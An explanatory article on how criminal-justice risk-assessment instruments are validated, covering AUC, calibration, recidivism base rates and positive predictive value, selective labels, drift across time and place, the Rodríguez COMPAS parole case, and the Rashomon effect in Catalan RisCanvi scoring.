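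The Expected Calibration Error can summarise the problem. It is the average gap between predicted and observed rates, weighted by the number of people in each group. The gaps here are 15, 25, 30 and 30 percentage points, so the average is 25. Once someone has collected the outcomes, the developer can easily fix the labels by replacing them with 5, 15, 30 and 50 per cent, and the AUC stays at 0.75.

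Good calibration is not enough by itself either, so an agency needs to know both the calibration and the AUC. An instrument that gave all 400 people a risk of 25 per cent would match the observed rate exactly, but its AUC would be 0.5 and it would not help the agency choose between them.

Overprediction of this kind occurs in practice. In *Validating the Minnesota Level of Supervision/Case Management Inventory (LS/CMI)*, Hamilton, Ursino and Kim examined 131,899 assessments that Minnesota staff completed between 2012 and 2022. The LS/CMI is a Canadian instrument from the same family as the LSI-R. Its predictions of general and violent recidivism were weak to moderate, and it consistently overestimated risk. Careless scoring is an unlikely explanation, because different assessors agreed very closely when they rated the same person. The researchers suggest instead that the instrument performed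 this way because nobody had fitted it to Minnesota's probation population. They propose recalibrating it, having counties use it consistently, or considering a locally developed instrument.

### What the reviews found

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi bring together three reviews of how well instruments perform. The review most relevant to sentencing, by Seena Fazel and colleagues (2022), covers studies of nine instruments that courts use at that stage. The AUCs ranged from 0.42 to 0.82, and from 0.57 to 0.75 in studies with more than 500 people.

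Chance probably explains much of the difference between the two ranges. In a study of 70 people, 20 of whom reoffend, an instrument with a true AUC of 0.65 could easily produce a result from 0.50 to 0.80. With 500 people, 150 of whom reoffend, the likely range is about 0.60 to 0.70 by a standard formula. A very high figure from a small study is weak evidence that the instrument is that accurate. But chance can hardly explain the whole spread from 0.57 to 0.75 among the larger studies, which probably also reflects real differences between instruments, places and definitions of recidivism.

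An older meta-analysis, by Fazel and others in 2012, pooled estimates for nine instruments from 68 studies in thirteen countries. The average AUC was 0.66 for offending in general, 0.72 for violent offending and 0.74 for sexual offending. An AUC of 0.66 means that, ignoring ties, the non-reoffender has the higher score in about one in three pairs of a reoffender and a non-reoffender. The higher AUCs for violent and sexual offending do not mean that a high-risk prediction is more often correct for those offences, because they are also rarer.

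Sarah Desmarais and colleagues (2021) reviewed studies of six instruments used in bail decisions, including COMPAS and the PSA, and found AUCs between 0.64 and 0.73. These figures come from defendants awaiting trial, so they don't establish how accurate the instruments are for people leaving prison. They do suggest that the modest results at sentencing are not unique to that stage.

None of this identifies a best instrument. NC State University (2016) described an earlier review by Desmarais's team, which found that the ranking of tools used in American corrections depended on the outcome being predicted. One tool best predicted violations of probation or parole conditions, while three others were more accurate for new crimes. An agency that chose a tool for its overall reputation could end up with one that predicts violations, such as missed appointments, better than new crimes.

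The greatest weakness in this research is the lack of information on calibration, which Fazel's 2022 review found very few studies reported. Researchers know fairly well how accurately the common instruments rank people by risk, but much less about whether about 40 per cent of people given a 40 per cent risk go on to reoffend. A sentencing judge or parole board may well read the number as a probability, so calibration is the information they need most.

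LSU's "accuracy" figures for the Louisiana tools might be AUCs expressed as percentages, which would explain why Shihadeh compared 62 per cent with a coin toss. If so, LARNA was weak but fairly ordinary compared with the tools in the reviews. TIGER's 0.80 would be higher than any AUC Fazel and colleagues found in a sentencing study of more than 500 people. That is possible, particularly if the test included many people who were very unlikely to return to prison, but it would need a published study to support it.

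### Who tested it, and where

An accuracy figure also depends on which records the tester used. The least demanding test reuses the records that the developers estimated the weights from. Cross-validation is better; in the ten-fold version, developers divide their records into ten parts, fit the model on nine, test it on the tenth, and repeat until each part has served once as the test. LSU says its researchers use this procedure for the new versions of TIGER they are developing for men and women.

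Cross-validation guards against chance patterns, but all ten parts come from the same place and years. It cannot detect the effect of police in another state making more arrests for minor offences, or of local courts keeping poorer records. *External validation* means testing the finished instrument on different people, preferably where it will be used. A test on later releases from the same prisons, such as the one Singh and Castillo ran in Catalonia, falls between the two.

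Instruments often predict less accurately when they are used somewhere new. Hamilton, Kigerl and colleagues (2024), in *Never Going to Let You Down*, call this predictive shrinkage. They write that agencies typically adopt ready-made instruments and wrongly assume that they will be equally accurate everywhere, and that people in the field know about the problem but commonly ignore it. Tennessee's prison department responded by working with the developers of the STRONG-R instrument to build a local version in stages. The CSG Justice Center, a policy organisation that publishes guidelines for agencies using these tools, says that predictive validity "is not a property" of the instrument itself. It advises agencies to test an instrument on local data, ideally before using it.

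*The LSI-R and the Compas*, an early external test by Fass, Heilbrun and colleagues, followed 975 men for 12 months after their release from New Jersey prisons between 1999 and 2002. Both instruments gave inconsistent results. A brochure could still have called either one "validated", because the term has no minimum standard, and a study can count as a validation even if it finds that an instrument is only slightly better than guessing.

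It also matters who runs the test. Developers choose the outcome, the length of the follow-up and the sample, and they may try several combinations before they publish one. They often have a product or a reputation to protect. Their figures may still be right, and they usually know the data better than anyone else, but outsiders have more reason to report a disappointing result. In Louisiana, the 62 and 80 per cent figures both come from the university that developed TIGER, and one of the people refining it is a former student of Shihadeh's who now works with the state's corrections department. The National Institute of Justice avoided this problem in its forecasting contest by keeping the outcomes secret and scoring every team's forecasts itself.

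Outside researchers can also have an interest in the results. Zachary Hamilton, who worked on both the Minnesota and the Tennessee research, specialises in developing new assessments, and both studies favour fitting instruments to local conditions. The Minnesota finding of overprediction across more than 130,000 assessments is still persuasive, because another team could easily check it using the same records.

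### Michigan's 30 per cent

In October 2026 the Michigan Department of Corrections announced a new system for assigning prisoners to security levels. The department expects it to predict a prisoner's risk of future violence about 30 per cent more accurately, according to *New Prisoner Classification System Announced By MDOC* (Mathews, 2026), a local news report that reprints the department's release. Recidiviz, a non-profit technology organisation, helped to develop the system, and a pilot is due to begin in selected men's prisons on 1 December 2026. The classification determines how freely a prisoner can move about and which activities he can join. It is separate from sentencing and parole, but agencies make similar claims about parole instruments, so this example is useful for working out what to ask about them.

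Cartwright (2026), in *Michigan Could Use AI To Predict Prisoner Behavior*, points out that the department has not explained how it arrived at the figure or disclosed what information the system uses, whether staff can override it, or how the department will check for bias. Some of the public discussion has instead been about whether the system is artificial intelligence. Recidiviz says that it does not use AI to classify prisoners, and Knutsson (2026), in *Is AI deciding who's dangerous in Michigan prisons?*, describes the system as a rules-based algorithm. A rules-based algorithm can be as inaccurate as any other method.

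"30 per cent more accurate" could mean several things. Suppose, purely for illustration, that the current system has an AUC of 0.60.

| What improves by 30 per cent | New AUC |
|---|---|
| The AUC itself | 0.78 |
| The share of pairs in the wrong order, which falls from 0.40 to 0.28 | 0.72 |
| The lead over guessing, which grows from 0.10 to 0.13 | 0.63 |

The first result would be outstanding and the last would be barely noticeable. The department might also mean that the new system identifies 30 per cent more of the prisoners who go on to be violent, say 52 out of 100 instead of 40. The department could achieve that without better predictions by lowering the threshold and placing more people in high security.

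For anyone to check the claim, the department would first have to define violence, because an allegation, a disciplinary finding and an assault that causes injury are different outcomes with different base rates. It would also have to give the prediction period, the accuracy measure, and the results for the old and new systems on the same prisoners, whose records the developers had not used to build the new system. If the measure depends on a threshold, the department should say how many people each system places above it. It should also explain how the test dealt with existing security levels. Staff watch prisoners at the highest level more closely and restrict their movements, so a prisoner's record of violence depends partly on the level the old system assigned.

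The timing is another reason for caution. The department says the pilot is meant to find out how well the tool performs, so the 30 per cent figure is an expectation. It may rest on a sound test using past records, but the department has not published one.

Prison systems can publish this kind of evidence. The University of New Mexico Institute for Social Research's *New Mexico Corrections Department NMCD External Classification Validation Study* examined two classification tools that nobody had validated since the state introduced them in 2003. The institute's later report, *Snapshot Analysis of the New Mexico Corrections Department's Prison Population*, identifies the outcome as serious violent misconduct and lists changes the researchers had recommended, which included giving more points for youth and fewer for the current conviction, and dropping factors that did not predict the outcome.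 The researchers also found that one item meant to measure drug and alcohol abuse was counting trafficking and distribution.

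## How do recidivism base rates change the meaning of a high score?

A parole board that sees a high score wants to know how likely the prisoner is to reoffend. That depends on how well the instrument separates reoffenders from other people, which an AUC measures, and on how common reoffending is, which is the base rate. Most people in the high band will reoffend even with a mediocre instrument if reoffending is common, but most will not even with a good instrument if it is rare.

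### There is no single recidivism rate

Published rates run from under 1 per cent to 82 per cent, because agencies count different events over different periods in different groups.

| Group | Event counted | Follow-up | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| US state prisoners released in 2008 (24 states) | Arrest | 10 years | 82% |
| | Return to prison | 10 years | 62% |
| US men released in 2012 after serving time for violence (34 states) | Arrest | 5 years | 66% |
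| | Conviction | 5 years | 49% |
| | Return to prison | 5 years | 43% |
| US women released in 2012 after serving time for violence (34 states) | Arrest | 5 years | 55% |
| | Conviction | 5 years | 38% |
| | Return to prison | 5 years | 27% |
| England and Wales, adults leaving custody, July to September 2024 | Proven reoffence | 1 year | 40.6% |
| – after a sentence under 12 months | Proven reoffence | 1 year | 68.2% |
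| – after a sentence of 12 months or more | Proven reoffence | 1 year | 22.9% |
| England and Wales, adults starting court orders, July to September 2024 | Proven reoffence | 1 year | 36.2% |
| Netherlands, adults leaving prison in 2019 | New crime leading to a criminal case | 2 years | 47% |
| Netherlands, after community service or probation supervision | New contact with the justice system | 2 years | about 34% |
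| California, prisoners released by the parole board | Any reoffending, not defined | Not stated | under 3% |
| | Violence against a person | Not stated | under 1% |

The American figures come from the Bureau of Justice Statistics, the US Justice Department's statistical agency. *Recidivism of Prisoners Released in 24 States in 2008* (Antenangeli and Durose, 2021) gives the ten-year arrest rate, and Clarke's *Justice Department Releases Ten-Year Recidivism Study* reports how many of the same people returned to prison. The five-year rates are from *BJS releases statistics on recidivism of females released from state prison* (2023). The agency's latest national group of released state prisoners is still the one from 2012. On its *Recidivism and Reentry* page, the agency warns against comparing that group directly with earlier ones, partly because the prison population had changed and the study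 covered more states.

The figures for people who had served time for violence count a new arrest, conviction or return to prison for any offence, so a man who went to prison for robbery and is later arrested for shoplifting is among the 66 per cent. The rate of violent reoffending has to be lower. Anyone using a scale that predicts violence needs the base rate for violence, and anyone using a scale that predicts sexual offending needs the base rate for sexual offending.

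The Ministry of Justice's *Quality statement proven reoffending statistics* defines a proven reoffence in England and Wales as one committed within a year that leads to a conviction, caution, reprimand or warning. The courts then have six more months to deal with it. The ministry's *Proven Reoffending Statistics Quarterly Bulletin, July to September 2024* (2026) notes that a court backlog can lower the rate by pushing convictions past the deadline, while faster courts can raise it. The rate can therefore change even when offenders' behaviour does not.

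The base rate can also change because different people leave prison. The reoffending rate for adults leaving custody fell from 44.0 to 40.6 per cent in a single quarter, which the bulletin attributes to a change in the mix of prisoners. An early-release scheme had let out more people with sentences of 12 months or more, who reoffend less. The two rates in the table imply that about 39 per cent of those released had served under 12 months. If the same two rates applied in the previous quarter, that share was about 47 per cent.

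The Dutch prison figure is from WODC (2023), the justice ministry's research centre, and was also 47 per cent for people released in 2010. The figure for community sentences, which covers both community service and probation supervision, is from *Hoe werken tijdens celstraf ervoor zorgt dat gevangenen later minder snel opnieuw* (2026), a report by the Dutch current affairs programme EenVandaag. *Cellen vol, recidive hoog*, an opinion article from Welingelichte Kringen, gives 27 per cent for people who completed a work sentence in 2022. Prisoners more often already have a criminal record, as EenVandaag points out, so the gap between prison and community sentences does not measure the effect of prison.

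The California figure, from CalMatters' *Many California prisoners get a second chance*, is the least well defined in the table. CalMatters treats the low rate as evidence of the commissioners' care, and it may be in part, but many of these prisoners are old and have served decades, which would lower the rate under any board. The figure also covers only people the board chose to release, so the rate among those it refused is unknown.

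### From the base rate to the meaning of a score

Three quantities determine the positive predictive value (PPV), the share of people in the high band who reoffend. They are the base rate *b*, the share *s* of reoffenders whom the instrument places in the high band, and the false positive rate *f*, the share of non-reoffenders it places there.

In a group of *N* people, *bN* reoffend, and *sbN* of those are in the high band. The other (1 − *b*)*N* people do not reoffend, but *f*(1 − *b*)*N* of them are in the high band as well. The PPV is the number of reoffenders in the band divided by everyone in it. *N* cancels, which leaves

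PPV = *sb* / (*sb* + *f*(1 − *b*))

This is Bayes' rule, the general rule for revising a probability in the light of new evidence. It is easier to use with odds. The odds of reoffending in the high band are *sb* to *f*(1 − *b*), so

odds after a high score = odds before the score × *s*/*f*

The ratio *s*/*f* shows how much a high score should change the estimated odds of reoffending. The base rate gives the starting odds, and people who focus on the score tend to leave it out.

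An instrument that places 65 per cent of reoffenders in the high band and keeps 65 per cent of the others out of it would have an AUC of about 0.71, which is respectable by the standards of the published reviews. Its false positive rate would be 35 per cent, so a high score would multiply the odds of reoffending by 0.65/0.35, or 1.86. The table applies the instrument to three groups of 1,000 people. Counts that come out at half a person are rounded so that the size of each band stays correct.

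| | Base rate 45% | Base rate 20% | Base rate 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| **People who reoffend** | 450 | 200 | 30 |
| – in the high band | 292 | 130 | 19 |
| – in the lower band | 158 | 70 | 11 |
| **People who do not reoffend** | 550 | 800 | 970 |
| – in the high band | 193 | 280 | 340 |
| – in the lower band | 357 | 520 | 630 |
| **Everyone in the high band** | 485 | 410 | 359 |
| **Everyone in the lower band** | 515 | 590 | 641 |
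| PPV | 60% | 32% | 5% |
| Share of the lower band who reoffend | 31% | 12% | 2% |

The instrument is 65 per cent accurate in all three groups, and its AUC is the same in each. But a person with a high score will probably reoffend if they belong to the group in the first column, and almost certainly will not if they belong to the group in the last. The first group's base rate of 45 per cent is close to the Dutch rate for people leaving prison, and the last group's 3 per cent is the upper limit of the Californian figure. Between the first group and the last, the number of reoffenders in the high band falls from 292 to 19, but the band itself shrinks by only about a quarter, from 485 people to 359. A board that looked only at the number of high scores would have little reason to suspect that anything had changed.

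Violent offending is rarer still. At a base rate of 1 per cent, the instrument would place 353 of 1,000 people in the high band, and six or seven of those 353 would commit a violent offence, giving a PPV of just under 2 per cent.

The same thing can happen within one prison system. Suppose the probation service in England and Wales used this instrument for everyone leaving custody, and it separated people equally well whatever their sentence. A high score would mean an 80 per cent chance of a proven reoffence for someone who had served under 12 months, and a 36 per cent chance for someone who had served longer. An official who knew only the average for the whole high band would underestimate the risk for the first group and overestimate it for the second. A well-built instrument would account for part of this difference by including sentence length or something closely related to it.

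Base rates also help explain why instruments overpredict when agencies import them. Suppose 45 per cent of the developers' group reoffended, and the manual correctly reports a rate of 60 per cent among high scorers. In a state where the base rate is 20 per cent, about 31 per cent of people in the same band would reoffend, even if the instrument ranked people just as well there. Something like this may explain why the LS/CMI overestimated risk in Minnesota.

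### How many people to hold

If a parole board keeps everyone in the high band in prison, it holds 1/PPV people for each reoffender among them. At a base rate of 45 per cent, the board would hold 485 people to stop 292 reoffenders, or about 1.7 people for each one. At 20 per cent it would hold about three, and at 3 per cent about 19, of whom 18 would not have reoffended if released. For violent offences at a base rate of 1 per cent, it would hold about 54.

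In the 3 per cent group, a board that picked prisoners at random would have to hold 33 people for each reoffender. The instrument reduces that to 19, but 18 of the 19 would be held unnecessarily, and whether that is acceptable depends on the offence. Holding everyone in the band makes sense only if one person's reoffending is at least about 18 times as bad as keeping one harmless person in prison. Some people would accept that ratio for murder, but few if any would accept it for shoplifting.

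These figures count reoffenders, and one reoffender may commit several offences. In England and Wales, reoffenders committed an average of 5.11 proven reoffences each during the year, according to the *Proven Reoffending Statistics Quarterly Bulletin, July to September 2024*. Holding one of them for that year could therefore prevent more than one offence. But the calculation assumes that prison prevents the offence altogether, when someone held for an extra year may commit it after release. The average also comes from a population in which reoffending is common, so it would be a mistake to apply it to people paroled after decades in prison.

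One remedy is to raise the threshold so that only people with very high scores enter the high band. The next table shows the effect of doing this for the group with a 3 per cent base rate. It assumes that the scores of reoffenders and non-reoffenders follow two bell curves of equal width, set far enough apart to give the AUC of 0.71.

| Non-reoffenders in the high band | Reoffenders in the high band | Reoffenders missed | PPV | People held per reoffender |
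|---|---|---|---|---|
| 582 of 970 (60%) | 25 of 30 | 5 | 4% | 24 |
| 340 of 970 (35%) | 19 of 30 | 11 | 5% | 19 |
| 97 of 970 (10%) | 9 of 30 | 21 | 8% | 12 |
| 19 of 970 (2%) | 3 of 30 | 27 | 14% | 7 |

The strictest threshold reduces the number of people the board holds from 359 to 22, sparing most of those who would not have reoffended. But 19 of the 22 would not have reoffended either, and the board releases 27 of the 30 people who would, losing most of the protection the instrument was meant to provide. No threshold produces a high band that consists mostly of people who would reoffend and also includes most of the people who would.

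If the base rate is 3 per cent, a high score would have to multiply the odds of reoffending by 32 for half of the high band to reoffend. An instrument that still flagged 65 per cent of reoffenders could then wrongly flag only 2 per cent of people who don't reoffend. On the same bell-curve assumption, its AUC would be about 0.96. The highest AUC in Fazel and colleagues' 2022 review of sentencing instruments was 0.82.

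### High bands in practice

Results from instruments in use are consistent with this arithmetic. For the old version of RisCanvi, the Catalan prison instrument, the error rates among people released in 2019 imply a PPV of about 55 per cent. Singh and Castillo's points system missed far fewer recidivists, but its PPV would have been about 44 per cent. A prisoner rated high risk by the old version was therefore more likely to be a recidivist than one rated high risk by the points system.

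The PPV depends heavily on the outcome being predicted, as the PSA's two arrest scales show. Among people with the top score, the rate of new arrest was 55 per cent on one scale and the rate of violent arrest was 11.1 per cent on the other, though the developers built both scales from the same cases. These figures are from bail, but the reason for the gap also applies to parole, where violent arrests are again a small share of all arrests.

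One prediction can therefore have a higher AUC than another but a lower PPV. The 2012 meta-analysis by Fazel and others found average AUCs of 0.66 for offending in general and 0.74 for sexual offending. If we again assume bell curves, and a threshold that classifies the same share of reoffenders and non-reoffenders correctly, that share is about 61.5 per cent for general offending and 67.5 per cent for sexual offending. If 45 per cent of a group commit some new offence and 5 per cent commit a sexual one (both invented rates), the PPV is 57 per cent for general offending and 10 per cent for sexual offending. A prison service that quoted only the AUCs would give the impression that its predictions of sexual offending were more trustworthy.

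### What "high risk" means

Most instruments convert the score into a band such as "high", and the official making the decision may see only that word. "High" can mean that a person is likely to reoffend, or only that he is more likely to reoffend than most people in his group. In the 3 per cent group, it is accurate only in the second sense. People in the high band are about three times as likely to reoffend as people in the lower band, but 95 per cent of those in the high band will not reoffend. A judge who reads "high risk" with no number attached has to guess the probability, and could easily guess above 50 per cent.

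Dyevre and Shahvaroughi ask whether a 20, 35 or 45 per cent chance of recidivism should count as high risk, and whether the threshold should be lower for violent crimes. There is a good argument that it should, because missing a violent offender does more harm. But a lower threshold changes what the label means. If missing a violent offender is treated as ten times worse than wrongly flagging someone, the cut-off is about 9 per cent, and "high risk of violence" can describe a man with a nine-in-ten chance of committing no violent offence. A judge who does not know that the developer has already lowered the threshold to reflect the seriousness of violence might count that seriousness again and treat the warning as stronger than it is.

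A label such as "high risk of recidivism" also doesn't specify the outcome or the period. Of the American men who had served time for violence, 66 per cent had a new arrest within five years and 43 per cent returned to prison. If the same invented instrument predicted each outcome equally well, a high score would mean a 78 per cent chance of a new arrest or a 58 per cent chance of a return to prison for these men over the same five years, depending on which outcome it predicted.

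Agencies could avoid most of this confusion by printing frequencies next to the band. For the 3 per cent group, the form might read: "Of 100 people with a score in this range, about 5 reoffend within the period. Of 100 people in the whole group, about 3 do." The form would also need to define reoffending and state the period. An agency can give these figures only if it has checked the instrument's calibration on its own population, so a band label, which can be printed without knowing the probability, is easier to produce.

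### What defenders of the tools can reply

Supporters of the instruments have some good arguments, including that low scores can be informative where high scores are not. In Burgess's 1928 table, for example, only one of the 68 men with the best scores violated parole. The best scores lowered the odds of a violation about 26-fold, while the worst raised them about eightfold. The groups are small, and Burgess drew up the points from the same kind of records, so a fresh test would probably give less impressive results. Still, a board that used the table only to find men it could safely release would have made very few mistakes.

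A low score is less informative when the base rate is already very low. In the 3 per cent group, 97 per cent of all people do not reoffend, compared with 98 per cent of those with lower scores. The board could have released all 1,000 people with nearly the same confidence. Low scores are most useful where reoffending is fairly common and the instrument can pick out a group in which it is rare.

Defenders can also correctly say that base rates affect human forecasts in the same way. A parole commissioner who relies on an interview and a thick file might correctly identify 65 per cent of the people who will reoffend and 65 per cent of those who will not. If the base rate is 3 per cent, he will still be wrong about 95 per cent of the people he considers dangerous. Replacing the tool with his judgment helps only if he is better at telling the two groups apart. A commissioner may occasionally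 know something that raises the odds far more than a score could, such as a credible threat against a named person, but few files contain such information.

The comparison with human judgement is a fair defence of the instruments, but a much poorer defence of keeping people in prison on a prediction. If neither a score nor a commissioner can identify the 30 people in 1,000 who will reoffend without also flagging several hundred who won't, a board has to decide whether to hold anyone on the basis of a prediction. A PPV that would be indefensible as a reason to refuse parole may still be adequate for deciding whom to phone with an offer of mental health care.

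## Why can a validated instrument still be wrong about a person?

A validation study compares scores with recorded outcomes across hundreds or thousands of people. It misses crimes that nobody recorded, and one prisoner's wrongly completed form barely affects the average. An instrument can therefore be properly validated and still give a particular prisoner a misleading score.

### Arrests and crimes

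Instruments predict whether the authorities will record an offence, not whether the person will commit one. In the data, an uncaught burglar looks the same as a man who has given up crime. Where the outcome is an arrest, a man whom police arrest by mistake counts as a recidivist. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai (2026), in *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice*, write that reliable figures exist only on who gets arrested, not on who commits crimes. Surveys of victims and offenders give some idea of how much crime occurs, but developers can rarely match the answers to individual parolees' files.

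An instrument validated against arrests can misjudge who is more likely to offend if police catch a larger share of offenders in some places than in others. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 parolees live in each of two districts and that 40 in each commit a new offence. Police patrol the first district heavily and arrest 30 of the 40, but in the second they arrest 15. An instrument that put the risk at 30 per cent for the first group and 15 per cent for the second would be perfectly calibrated to arrests, and a validation study would confirm this, although the two groups offended at the same rate. If police caught the same share of offenders everywhere, the instrument would underestimate how often people offend but could still rank them correctly.

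This can happen even if the developer leaves the district out. People from a heavily policed area collect more past arrests, which many instruments count, and they are later more likely to be arrested again. Predictions can then reinforce the pattern. Washington Monthly describes how researchers at the Human Rights Data Analysis Group tested PredPol, a program that forecasts where crime will happen, by rebuilding it from its published description and applying it to police records. Even with crime spread evenly across a city, the program directed officers to the areas that already had the most recorded crime, where they would find more crime and seem to confirm the forecast. PredPol forecasts places rather than people, but something similar could happen on parole if officers watch high-risk parolees more closely and so notice more of their violations.

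Convictions are a better measure than arrests in one respect, because a court has tested the accusation, which is partly why Singh and Castillo object to using arrests. But a conviction still depends on someone detecting the offence, and a stricter definition of recidivism leaves out more crimes. The distortion is probably smallest for serious violence, which victims and witnesses often report, and largest for offences such as drug possession, which police mostly discover by searching people.

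### Prisoners the board did not release

Developers can observe reoffending only in people who were free to reoffend. This gap in the data, known as *selective labels*, matters most when officials decide whom to release using facts that the instrument does not record. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi give expressions of remorse and a gang tattoo as examples. They also find that validation studies often pay too little attention to how outcomes came to be observed.

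In a hypothetical example, 200 prisoners have the same high score, and half of them have a stable home to go to. The instrument does not include this information, but the parole board learns it at the hearing. The board favours prisoners with a home and otherwise chooses at random.

| | Prisoners | Would reoffend if released | Released | Released and reoffended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable home | 100 | 20 | 80 | 16 |
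| No stable home | 100 | 60 | 20 | 12 |
| Total | 200 | 80 | 100 | 28 |

The true reoffending rate for this score is 40 per cent, but the developer sees only the 100 people the board released and records a rate of 28 per cent. That figure will be right for the people the board releases as long as it keeps choosing them in the same way. If the state later tells the board to release everyone with this score because 28 per cent seems acceptable, 40 per cent of them will reoffend.

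The error can also be in the opposite direction. A board easily swayed by charm might release 20 of the prisoners with a home and 80 of those without, making the recorded rate 52 per cent. A board that chose at random would cause no distortion.

Selective release can make an instrument look worse than it is. Suppose a parole board releases nearly everyone with a low score, and 15 per cent of them reoffend. If the board released every high scorer, 40 per cent would reoffend, but among the high scorers it does release, the rate is 28 per cent. A validation study would then find a gap of 13 percentage points between low and high scorers, when the true gap is 25.

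The problem of missing outcomes is most obvious at bail, where the developers of the PSA had to leave out defendants who stayed in jail. Most prisoners are eventually released, so parole researchers can often observe them later. But if the board refuses a man at 30 and releases him at 38, researchers see only how he behaves at 38. At sentencing, when someone goes to prison, they cannot observe how he would have behaved on probation during the same years. Researchers have methods for estimating these missing outcomes, which they need most when comparing instruments with judges.

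### Weights from another time or place

An instrument's probabilities are based on the people its developers studied, who may have lived in another country or left prison ten years earlier. Imrey and Dawid (2015) write in *A Commentary on Statistical Assessment of Violence Recidivism Risk* that risk assessments can "age-out" as violence in a society rises or falls.

The Catalan prison data illustrate how large such drift can be. Of the people released from 2010 to 2014, 44 per cent became recidivists within five years, compared with 29 per cent of those released in 2019. If everyone's odds of recidivism fell by the same proportion, a man whose risk was 60 per cent in the older data would have had a risk of about 44 per cent in 2019.

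Singh and Castillo also report how the current version of RisCanvi performed in both periods. It placed 15.3 per cent of recidivists above its cut-off in the earlier group and 15.7 per cent in the later one, while the share of non-recidivists it wrongly flagged rose from 2.9 to 5.2 per cent. Together with the base rates, these figures imply that about 81 per cent of the people it flagged in the first period were recidivists, but only 55 per cent in the second. The lower base rate accounts for about half of the drop, and the higher false positive rate for the rest.

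The difference between the earlier and later results may not all reflect a real change in behaviour. Some of the earlier prisoners may have been among those used to build the instrument, which would make it look more accurate in the early results. The five years after release in 2019 also included the pandemic, which may have reduced both crime and the number of people courts sent to prison. Whatever the cause, a staff member who relied on the older results would overestimate the risk of a prisoner with a high score.

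An instrument can be wrong when it is moved between groups of people, just as it can when it is moved between decades. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite research in which an instrument that ignored gender overpredicted reoffending by women because it scored them like men with similar records. In Catalonia, such an instrument could underpredict reoffending by women, since 47 per cent of the women released became recidivists, compared with 38 per cent of the men. Women made up only 655 of the 17,542 releases, so a formula fitted to everyone would mostly reflect the men.

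The usual remedy is to refit the instrument on recent local records. In Catalonia, however, officials produce these records by applying the legal definition of recidivism by hand, and they do not do so regularly. Singh and Castillo therefore wrote a program to apply the definition, and revised the program until its results matched those of specialists at the Catalan justice department. This removes the backlog of manual work, but with a five-year follow-up, the newest complete records still describe people who left prison at least five years ago.

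### The Rodríguez case

A correctly fitted instrument also gives the wrong answer if someone fills in the form incorrectly. In the three-item instrument from the worked example, wrongly recording that a man has three or more convictions adds three points to his score. A man who should score two, which is low risk, would instead score five, which is high risk, and his estimated probability of arrest would rise from 25 to 52.5 per cent.

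Glenn Rodríguez believed that a mistake of this kind had cost him his parole in New York. Rebecca Wexler, a lawyer who worked for the Legal Aid Society of New York City, told his story in *Washington Monthly* in 2017. At 16 he had taken part in an armed robbery of a car dealership that left an employee dead, and a court convicted him of second-degree murder. Twenty-six years later, he had gone a decade without a disciplinary infraction. He had trained service dogs for wounded veterans and volunteered for a youth programme, and he had a job and housing waiting for him.

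In July 2016 the parole board refused to release Rodríguez, saying that his high COMPAS score for prison misconduct was of significant concern. New York's version of COMPAS uses two separate inputs on misconduct, the prisoner's official disciplinary record and question 19, which asks whether the person appears to have "notable disciplinary issues". The staff member who assessed Rodríguez had ticked "yes".

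The company that sold COMPAS treated its weights as a trade secret, so Rodríguez could not calculate how much the answer affected his score. He compared his results with those of other prisoners. One man had the same answers as his apart from question 19. When staff reassessed another man and changed only his "yes" to that question, his score fell from 8 to 1 on a ten-point scale. Rodríguez complained, and in September a coordinator wrote to him that the answer should be changed before his next hearing, but nobody changed it. He went before the board again in January 2017 with the same high score, and this time the commissioners granted him parole.

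Wexler was arguing against trade secrecy, and her account relies heavily on Rodríguez himself. The score that fell from 8 to 1 was another man's, so it does not show exactly what Rodríguez's corrected score would have been. But the coordinator accepted in writing that the answer was wrong, and the other man's result suggests that a single opinion could move someone from one end of the scale to the other. The second hearing shows that the high score did not bind the board, and it remains unclear how much the score contributed to the first refusal.

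A validation study would probably not have revealed the problem. As Imrey and Dawid point out, staff also make mistakes on the forms that developers use to build and test an instrument, so the published rates already reflect those mistakes. Suppose that 5 in every 100 people with a score of 8 have that score because of a wrong tick, both in the validation study and in practice. The rate for that score will be correct for the 100 people together but much too high for those five. Only someone who checks the individual forms can find them.

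Prisoners in New York still had trouble doing so years later. The parole board was using COMPAS in 2023, when the law professor Martha Rayner criticised its lack of transparency in a newspaper article noted by Fordham Law News (*Times Union*, 2023). Software can also contain mistakes, which may affect everyone it scores. In the Netherlands, the OxRec instrument ran with swapped formulas.

### Seventy-eight ways to score the same prisoners

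Even when the records are accurate and the forms are filled in correctly, a person's rating can depend on which of several good instruments an agency chooses. Statisticians call the existence of many equally accurate models the *Rashomon effect*, after Akira Kurosawa's 1950 film, in which several people give credible but incompatible accounts of the same crime. Singh and Castillo measured its effects in Catalonia.

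The researchers had the prisoner's last RisCanvi assessment for each of the 17,542 releases between 2010 and 2019. Staff had typically completed it six to nine months before the release. The researchers fitted points systems to the earlier releases and tested them on the 1,881 people released in 2019. They searched for the best system ten times, each from a different starting point. In each run, they then looked around the best system for others whose error on the earlier releases was no more than one percentage point higher, and kept those with the most even error rates across groups defined by age, sex and nationality. This left 78 systems, any of which the prison service could have defended as a reasonable choice.

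All 78 systems gave the same prediction for nearly 70 per cent of the people released in 2019. For the other 30 per cent, about 560 people, the prediction depended on the system. Most of these people had scores close to the cut-off. The choice of system could matter a good deal to them, since prosecutors have cited RisCanvi scores in parole proceedings.

The systems agreed in 91 per cent of comparisons because they mostly made mistakes about the same people. If their errors had been spread evenly over everyone, systems that are each right about 65 per cent of the time would have agreed in only about 54 per cent. In that case, about 27 of the 78 systems would be wrong about each person, so 27 × 51 = 1,377 of the 3,003 possible pairs would disagree. Among the 30 per cent of people whose predictions were not unanimous, two randomly chosen systems disagreed about three times in ten.

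Earlier studies, some using COMPAS data, often found more disagreement. Singh and Castillo suggest that the additional requirements they set may explain the difference. Every system had to have fairly even error rates between groups, and none could raise a prisoner's score for making progress in rehabilitation. They examined only 78 points systems, and adding more could only increase the number of people affected, so the 30 per cent is a minimum for the larger set of systems that would meet the same standards.

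Their remedy is to give each prisoner the lowest score that any of the 78 systems produces, so he counts as a predicted recidivist only if all of them predict that he will reoffend. They base this on the legal principle of *favor rei*, which resolves doubt in favour of the accused. The table shows the results for 2019, with approximate numbers of people in brackets.

| | Non-recidivists wrongly flagged | Recidivists missed |
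|---|---|---|
| RisCanvi version in use | 5.2% (69) | 84.3% (460) |
| One new points system, average of ten runs | 43.0% (574) | 17.0% (93) |
| Lowest score from the 78 systems | 27.8% (371) | 31.1% (170) |

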